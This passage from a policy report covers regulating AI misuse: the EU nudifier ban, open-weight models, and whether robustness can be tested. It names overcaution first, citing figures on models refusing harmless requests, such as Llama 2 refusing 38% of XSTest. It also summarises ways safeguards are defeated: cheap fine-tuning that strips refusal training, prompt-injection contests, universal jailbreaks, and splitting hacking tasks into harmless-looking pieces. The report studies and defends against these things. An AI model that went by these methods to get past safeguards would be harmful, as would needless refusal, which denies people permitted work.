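- The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material.
- The system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

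The second case covers general-purpose chatbots and image generators. It matters because the scandal that drew most attention to the problem involved the chatbot Grok. A recital lists suitable safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and systems for detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

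So a ban on a harmful use became a robustness requirement once it had to cover tools with legitimate uses. A company that sells an image generator in Europe must now ask how often a jailbreak may succeed before its safeguards become inadequate, and the Regulation doesn't specify a rate. The ban is still easier to apply than Article 15 because it concerns a single kind of output that most people can recognise, so a tester knows what counts as a failure.

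The Regulation also bans using a system for the purpose of making such material, but this applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. That case falls under criminal law, where a relevant law exists. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing such images when this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

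### The first day of the ban

Early results of the EU's ban on nudifiers were poor. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

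Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the ban, which protects only identifiable real people, because a site could claim that it would have recognised and refused a real victim. Mantzarlis therefore suggests letting regulators see fully how the sites process photographs, or giving them legal protection to test the sites with real pictures donated by volunteers.

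One day is too short a time to judge a law, and much of the enforcement system was new or missing. National authorities enforce most of the ban, together with the Commission's AI Office. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that Germany's authority had received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. Austria had not yet named an authority, the country's Green party complained in a press release (Grüne, 2026). In Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, the responsible office was five months old.

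The largest fine under the Act, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, may do little to deter the operators. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a nudifier with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, if an authority could find it and collect the fine.

An operator's location seems to matter more than the size of the fine. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Its operator was therefore within an EU country's reach. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 200 websites, linked about one in six women in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. It found that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest services.

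Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on the companies that such sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars. These companies have offices, lawyers and assets in Europe. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifiers, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Such pressure can make a site hard to find or pay for, even if nobody identifies its owner.

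### What an open-weight model does to safeguards

At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which cannot control downloaded copies.

Refusal training gives little protection when misusers can train a model further. It changes how the model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge and skill in place, and a fairly small amount of further training can reverse it. Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to remove the refusal training from Meta's model. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) reduced the time needed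 for a newer model of the same size to 30 minutes.

Closed models are harder to break than open-weight ones. According to the summary published with Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise, though the summary doesn't explain which models were compared. Davies attacks models for the UK's AI Security Institute, usually with the developers' cooperation, and measures difficulty by how long his team needs, which he calls a rough metric. In the talk itself, he said only that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

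Many open models have no protection to remove. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of leading image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of the nine tools tested would undress a woman when plainly asked. The article also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation.

Under the EU ban, Koever explains, responsibility shifts to anyone who removes an open model's safeguards, who becomes liable for the result as if it were a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against making open-source developers answer for every conceivable misuse, which it thought would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. But the original developer is still responsible for misuse that needs no "significant technical modification", and the Regulation doesn't define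 that phrase. Half an hour of training is a technical modification, but it is debatable whether something so quick is significant.

### Protection that survives further training

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by training a model to resist later retraining. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that safeguards built this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack defeated both this defence and another. Nasr and colleagues later found a similar weakness in defences against jailbreaks.

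Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without harming their performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The team reported that this was more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods.

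This is the best result so far for open models, but it has two limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with the right documents could get round the filter. The method also suits rare, specialised knowledge better than general skills. For example, a romance fraudster mostly needs a model that can write friendly messages, and no developer can filter out that ability.

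Filtering may also make an image generator's output worse. In November 2022, Stability AI filtered nudity from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image model. Users complained that it drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version two weeks later. A rival may choose not to filter, and misusers can then download its model instead.

### The GPAI Code's exemption for weaker models

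Under Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. The duty does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that is available for download, and it ends once the developer publishes a model's weights.

The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Suppose a company's model succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated break-ins and a rival publishes one that succeeds in 70. Guarding the weaker model no longer keeps hacking ability from anyone, and the company can spend the money elsewhere. However, the commitment doesn't specify whether a model must be worse in every respect. A model could be worse than an open one at hacking and most other tasks but better at biology, and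 its theft would still matter.

The exemption also makes a European security duty depend on what developers anywhere in the world publish. Each time one of them publishes a stronger model, more of the less capable closed models may become exempt, even if that developer never signed the Code.

The exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised access. Measure 5.1 still requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, so an open model's lack of filters doesn't entitle a signatory to remove its own. A company that wants to publish its weights would find this measure very hard to meet, since no known safeguard reliably survives retraining. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable even without the safeguards.

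OpenAI attempted this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than the company's closed o3 model and added little to what existing open models could do. This is a better test than counting refusals, but the comparison with existing open models has the same weakness as the exemption. If each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk.

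### Chinese models in American companies

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and both misusers and ordinary businesses use them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House of Representatives committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

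The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Congress can't easily regulate how a laboratory in Hangzhou trains its models, but it can decide what an American contractor may use. Such a rule would protect the contractor's customers from a poorly defended model, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from downloading the same model, because it would apply only to federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

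### Which attackers each approach reaches

Supporters of regulating developers reply that misusers are numerous, hard to identify and often abroad, while the developers of the most capable models are few and well known. When a developer improves a filter, the change affects every customer at once, including misusers the police will never find.

The record of misuse also weakens the claim that attackers simply switch to another model. The radio propagandist in Bangui and the dating-app studio both used Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies was after an unreleased Claude model. Running a large model privately takes money, equipment and some skill, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models therefore still matter against misusers who want convenience or the highest capability,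 but much less against people making fake nudes, which open models already make well enough.

| Attacker | Rules against misusers and uses | Rules on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who jailbreaks a hosted model under their own name | Strong: the developer can close the account and the police can trace the user | Make the jailbreak more difficult |
| Customer abroad using stolen keys | Weak: identity checks see the keys' owner, and arrest is unlikely | Apply whoever the customer is |
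| Sender of a prompt injection | The law covers the attack, but the sender is hard to find | Can limit the damage through the system's permissions |
| Website built on an open-weight model | Bans work if the operator, or a company it depends on, is within reach | Reach the model's developer mainly before release |
| Person running an altered model at home | Police may find out after someone is harmed | Reach only the decisions about training data and release |
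| Group working for a foreign government | Very weak, apart from sanctions and account closures | Can make theft and misuse of closed models more expensive |

When someone runs an altered model at home, almost all the decisions that can prevent misuse are made before anyone has done anything wrong. The developer chooses what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights at all. If the developer's country has no rules on these choices, other governments can prosecute the users they catch and prepare the likely victims, for example by having banks delay suspicious payments.

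## Can a rule set a level of robustness that can be tested?

A rule on how well an AI system must resist attack is enforceable only if someone can check whether a system complies. Supporters of binding law expect regulators to find a workable test, as they have for car brakes and fire doors. Supporters of voluntary codes would wait until engineers agree on one. Researchers who break defences doubt that a test result means much. People who would rather prosecute misusers see that doubt as a reason to leave safeguards out of the law.

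*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 of the EU AI Act as covering how a deployed system behaves when users or third parties deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. On this reading, an authority needs to be able to examine that behaviour as well as the provider's paperwork. A legislator or standards body could write the requirement in five ways.

| Requirement | What it measures | How a provider could game it | Who could check it |
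|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum attack success rate on a fixed test | Resistance to known attacks | Train the model on the test | Anyone with the test and access to the system |
| Survival of an adaptive attack with a stated budget | Resistance to one kind of attacker | Choose a weak attacker or tell it too little | A skilled outside team |
| Minimum expert hours to break the system | The effort behind the first break | Hire testers who don't know this kind of system | A few specialist teams |
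| Mathematical guarantee | The worst case within a defined set of inputs | Define the set too narrowly | Specialists who can check the proof and the code |
| Written safety case | Whether evidence supports a claim of acceptable risk | Leave out evidence against the claim | A regulator with expertise and access to the evidence |

### Attack success on a fixed test

The simplest requirement is a maximum attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. It takes little work to check, and two testers should get nearly the same result.

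Providers can also prepare for a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and cut their pollution only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI provider can improve its model's score without such blatant cheating by training the model on published attacks, whether or not it gets better at resisting new ones.

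Even an honestly reported success rate depends on how many tries the testers allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The study counted the new method as successful if any of 392 tries at a harmful request worked, but gave the older method only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. The model, set to give unusually varied answers, complied at least once with 83% of them. A legal limit on the success rate therefore means very little unless it also fixes the number of tries.

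Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's policy on political activities, only one clearly did.

Testers also need a judge, usually another AI model, to decide whether an answer counts as a success, and judges make mistakes:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate))

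If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a judge that recognises 90% of successes but mistakes 5% of failures for successes will report a success rate of about 5.9%. A provider that met a 1% limit would therefore fail the test because of the judge's errors. These errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

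### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A criminal with a program that sends emails can make 300 attempts in minutes, so a 1% limit protects people only if another measure, such as closing accounts, restricts the number of attempts.

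Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would succeed in more than 99% of cases. But even after 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, so some targets were probably much harder than others. Safeguards reduced that figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A limit would therefore have to specify what the model is doing as well as how many attempts the attacker gets.

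Even a clean test result leaves some doubt. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks and none works. The 95% upper bound on the success rate p is then about 0.3%, found by solving (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.05. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would all fail only 5% of the time, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test. If the provider took its 1,000 attacks from last year's published collections, the test did not measure resistance to a style of attack invented this year. If that new style works one time in 20, an attacker needs about 60 emails for a 95% chance of success, so customers can lose their data even though the provider passed the test honestly. The defence described earlier, whose attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attack, failed in much this way.

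*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) shows how much the measured success rate depends on which attacks are used. In a public contest, almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and roughly 3.4% succeeded. When the organisers used selected attacks from the contest, the success rate for most models approached 100% within ten tries.

### Attackers with a stated budget

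A requirement to survive an adaptive attack avoids the problem of stale tests, but it has to specify the attacker's number of tries, computing power, working time and knowledge of the defence. Makers of safes have long worked to requirements like this. To earn the American TL-30 rating, a safe's door must resist attack for 30 minutes of working time by experts with a specified range of tools.

The test must also use a strong attack. Some defences for image classifiers hide the information that an attack program uses to improve its next attempt, which researchers call gradient masking. The attack then fails, although an input that fools the classifier still exists. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a free tool with more than 50 attacks that checks for masking before running the attacks that need the most computation. On a standard image benchmark, 92% of the cases it flagged were real.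 Talluri also found that average robustness across types of attack was 23.5 percentage points higher than robustness to the worst type. A provider that reports the average may make its system look much safer than it is, since an attacker will choose the type that works.

Public contests can supply many adaptive attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or 34 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Successes accumulated steadily,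 with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

These rates probably overstate what a criminal would achieve per attempt, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack. They also depend on which attempts are counted. The overall rate was 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues plan new contests every quarter. A rule could refer to the latest contest instead of a fixed list, though providers wouldn't know in advance exactly what they had to withstand.

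Counting the hours experts need to get past a system's defences, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does informally, is useful because criminals have limited time too. But the effort varies enormously between attackers. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams tried to get prompt injections past the defences of an email assistant. Successful teams averaged 89 tries before their first success against a filter that classifies text and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The standard deviations were 426 and 948, so a few teams must have needed far more tries than the rest. The averages also exclude teams that never succeeded. A regulator that hired a single team could therefore get a very different result depending on which team it chose.

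Measuring robustness in hours also captures only the time to the first break. A burglar has to open each safe separately, but once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person can use it in seconds.

### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could remove the dependence on testers' skill. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works in four steps:

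1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the classifier label every copy.
3. Give the original image the most common label.
4. Use the vote to calculate how far an attacker could alter the image without changing that label.

That distance is the certified radius, R:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

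Here p<sub>A</sub> is the probability of the most common label under noise, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability of the runner-up. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes about 2.33. The program estimates a lower bound for p<sub>A</sub> and an upper bound for p<sub>B</sub> from the vote, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

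The proof works because a small alteration to an image hardly changes which noisy copies are likely. If 99% of the copies around the original get the label "cat", most of the copies around a slightly altered image must get it too. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 99% and p<sub>B</sub> = 1%, the radius is about 1.16. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the classifier would very probably still give the right label.

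The method does not carry over to free text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that language models work with a fixed vocabulary, for which this kind of noise has no clear meaning. A word is not a quantity to which 0.3 can be added. Distance is also a problem, because two requests for the same thing may share no words, while adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A jailbreaker also has no reason to stay close to any original text.

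Researchers have therefore proved narrower results. *CluCERT* (2025), which applies smoothing to language models, draws on earlier certificates that cover attacks limited to replacing certain words or making a small number of edits. Alexander Robey and colleagues' *SmoothLLM* (2023) alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee depends on the assumption that a jailbreak stops working once enough characters have changed. This is reasonable for the gibberish strings that some attack programs produce, but a jailbreak written as a persuasive paragraph still works with a few typos.

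*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) goes further by analysing this whole family of defences theoretically and presenting a method that its developers report is effective against adaptive attacks. A rule that accepted such guarantees would still have to state which attacks they must cover. Otherwise, a provider could certify its product against an attack that nobody uses. Regulators would also need to check the software that issues the certificates. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

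### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required offshore oil operators to produce safety cases since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a robustness claim to specify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for success. For the accountancy firm's email assistant, the claim might be that attackers will obtain confidential files fewer than three times a year. The provider expects 500 malicious emails a year. It estimates that the model will follow 10% of them and that the staff who approve outgoing messages will miss 5% of the resulting leaks. These estimates give 2.5 leaks a year, so the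 claim holds.

As these invented figures show, a strength of the method is that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. If an adaptive attacker gets the model to follow 96% of the emails, the same calculation gives 24 leaks. Staff who approve hundreds of messages a day may also miss far more than 5%. Under this method, the provider also gets credit for the human check, which it would not get from a test of the model alone.

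But people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe anyway and missed the hazard. A regulator therefore has to look for evidence that a safety case leaves out, and the same applies to the similar model reports that the GPAI Code requires.

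### Turning Article 15 into tests

Several groups have tried to convert Article 15 into something an engineer or auditor can use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, offer one of the few versions that produces a number. Their software attacks a system before each release and compares its pass rate, the share of attacks it resists, with a threshold:

threshold = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (pass rate the provider claimed − decline it declared tolerable)

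With a minimum of 90%, a claim of 97% and a tolerable decline of 2 points, the system must resist 95% of attacks. A competitor that claimed only 91% would have to resist only 90%. Under this formula, a provider can lower its target by claiming less unless the minimum is demanding, and no harmonised standard yet provides a minimum. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the figures involve choice, and they have the provider record each one and its source so that an assessor can dispute it.

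The software was tried on two companies' systems. One was an advisory chatbot in a regulated field, and it had never been tested against attacks. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted its confidential instructions and 8% obtained advice it was meant to withhold. The software found all eight problems that a manual audit had found, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. It also detected when the company rebuilt the chatbot's document library. Three rebuilds had raised the rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed. One-off certification would not have detected this increase.

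The other system wrote marketing copy. Its filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but misleading, so its score depended on which kind of text testers used. The main omission is adaptive attacks, in which attackers change their methods in response to the defence. Even a perfect result on 200 fixed attacks would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those 200.

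Most other attempts check records rather than attack the system. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), Buscemi and colleagues match the Act's requirements to methods such as stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, and red teaming. The assessor checks whether the provider conducts red teaming. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into questions for makers of recruitment systems, such as which technical measures sustain cybersecurity and whether those measures affect other legal requirements. The maker of the CV-ranking system could answer all of these questions without learning how often hidden text works.

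Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) automated the reading of such answers in *ComplianceAtlas*. Their program looks for 15 or more types of gap, including a lack of adversarial testing. On 41 answers about nine systems, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. The best alternative scored 0.53. Their program can detect that a company described no attack tests, but not that the tests it described were poor.

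Owotogbe and colleagues compiled 44 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. The practitioners added one that was not in the publications, on components and suppliers outside the provider's control. About 81% of their ratings were favourable. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so it is not known whether they would catch weak systems.

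The official draft from CEN and CENELEC covers more types of attack than any of these. It includes tests for poisoning and data theft, combined red teaming, and events that should trigger a new test. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It leaves conventional security to other standards and applies to high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing that the Parliament updates.

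### Refused requests and lost accuracy

A provider could pass nearly any of these tests with a system that refuses everything. A rule that limits successful attacks therefore also needs to limit how often the system refuses honest users.

Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test for this, *XSTest* (2023), from 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process in the programming language Python. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Newer filters can do much better. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

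Even a small increase in refusals affects many people, because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious. A filter that stops 95 of those and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest turns away about 3,800 honest requests, or 40 for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable if the attackers want help with a biological weapon but not if they want rude jokes, so a single refusal limit for all products would make little sense. Tamponi and colleagues similarly write that a video filter for children should exclude some acceptable videos to be safe, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that detects thieves.

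In systems that classify or predict, greater robustness often reduces accuracy, which Article 15 also protects. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ordinary photographs correctly at a noise level σ of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. More noise can give a larger certified radius, but a hospital would not accept a scanner that misreads healthy patients' images, even if it were better protected against an attack that may never happen.

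### Process or outcome

Many rules regulate process because outcomes are so hard to measure. Commitment 8 of the GPAI Code, for example, covers only process. According to the European Commission, it requires a company to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. An official can check most of this from an organisation chart and a budget.

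Process rules don't require a regulator to know how to attack a model, and they don't punish a careful company for an attack nobody could have foreseen. But a company can fill every required post, hold every required meeting and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions in strangers' emails. If the measurement is sound, that company would fail under a rule on outcomes, while others would be free to find the cheapest defence that works.

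A legislator could also require a specified adaptive test and publication of the results, without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare products, and regulators would collect the data they need to set a pass mark later. If the test turned out to be poor, it would have done little harm, because regulators would not have banned or approved any product based on it.

A study of whether test scores predict attacks in use would largely settle the dispute. Two independent teams with the same budget would attack, say, 20 email assistants before release. The companies using the assistants would then record attempted and successful attacks for a year. If the two teams produced similar scores, and the assistants with better scores suffered fewer successful attacks without refusing many more honest requests, a legislator could set a level with some confidence. If the teams' scores differed widely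 or did not predict successful attacks, a numerical limit would be arbitrary, and it would be better for rules to focus on process and on what the assistants are allowed to do.

The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues suggests that models can be ranked by robustness. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the most vulnerable model still failed 17 times as often as the least vulnerable. The contest did not test whether the ranking holds for products in use.

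## Do requirements and investment make attacks harder?

A rule with no pass mark could still be worth having if it made developers spend more on defence and that spending made attacks harder. There is good evidence that spending has this effect. The best-protected models are much harder to jailbreak than they were in 2024, though the worst-protected ones are still easy to jailbreak. It is less clear that rules led to this improvement.

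Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has the newest detailed results. Anthropic paid outside firms to attack the model's safeguards against hacking requests. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to 2 of 100 questions on subjects with both good and bad uses.

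The testers did find a partial workaround. In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs split a hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do the same without help, though this is a prediction rather than a test result.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose and ran the tests itself.

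Other companies are far behind. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July for the research organisation FAR.AI. They tried combinations drawn from 67 known jailbreak techniques and called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

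| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

A zero in this table is weaker evidence than it looks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Even if 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could be 0.3%, which would mean about 300,000 working combinations. Timm and colleagues also didn't test adaptive attacks. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 passed their test too, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak that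 got it to answer every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which probably describes the same UK AISI test, reports that the team needed about six hours.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the model's launch in June 2026, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will eventually find one.

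### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced models. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, and the answers it extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse. For another leading model, released six months later, an expert needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. That is about 40 times as long, but the comparison comes from one team's work on two models and doesn't establish how fast protection improves in general.

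Protection also varied widely between types of request and between companies. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, said in his December 2025 talk that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. UK AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The six hours needed to break a model on hacking requests in 2026 suggest that strong protection has since spread beyond biology, at least at OpenAI.

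UK AISI attributes most of the variation in how well models resist attack to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences, and to which products they choose to protect. Differences in general ability, measured by a science exam, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in data from a public contest the institute ran with Gray Swan (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that the smaller model filtering its traffic cannot.

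### How the layers work together

Isabella Duan and colleagues surveyed these defences in August 2026 in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. They group current practice into five interventions. Two change the model itself (filtering the training data and further training afterwards), two operate once people are using it (monitoring and access control), and the fifth is evaluation before release, which informs decisions about the others. In a well-protected system, the layers come into play in roughly this order:

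1. Before training, the developer filters dangerous material out of the data.
2. Refusal training deals with requests that would draw on dangerous knowledge the model still has.
3. Access controls determine which version a customer can use. For example, vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Claude Fable with fewer restrictions.
4. When a request arrives, a classifier (here, a smaller AI model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden) checks it and can block it.
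5. A classifier also checks the reply, and can stop the model partway through an answer.
6. Afterwards, the company searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and restricts or closes accounts. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

A second layer of defense adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attacks and a classifier also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, 10% still get through and the classifier adds no protection. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend filters that work independently of the model, along with others that monitor its reasoning and internal signals.

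Monitoring requires stored data. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy has a commercial cost.

### What classifiers cost

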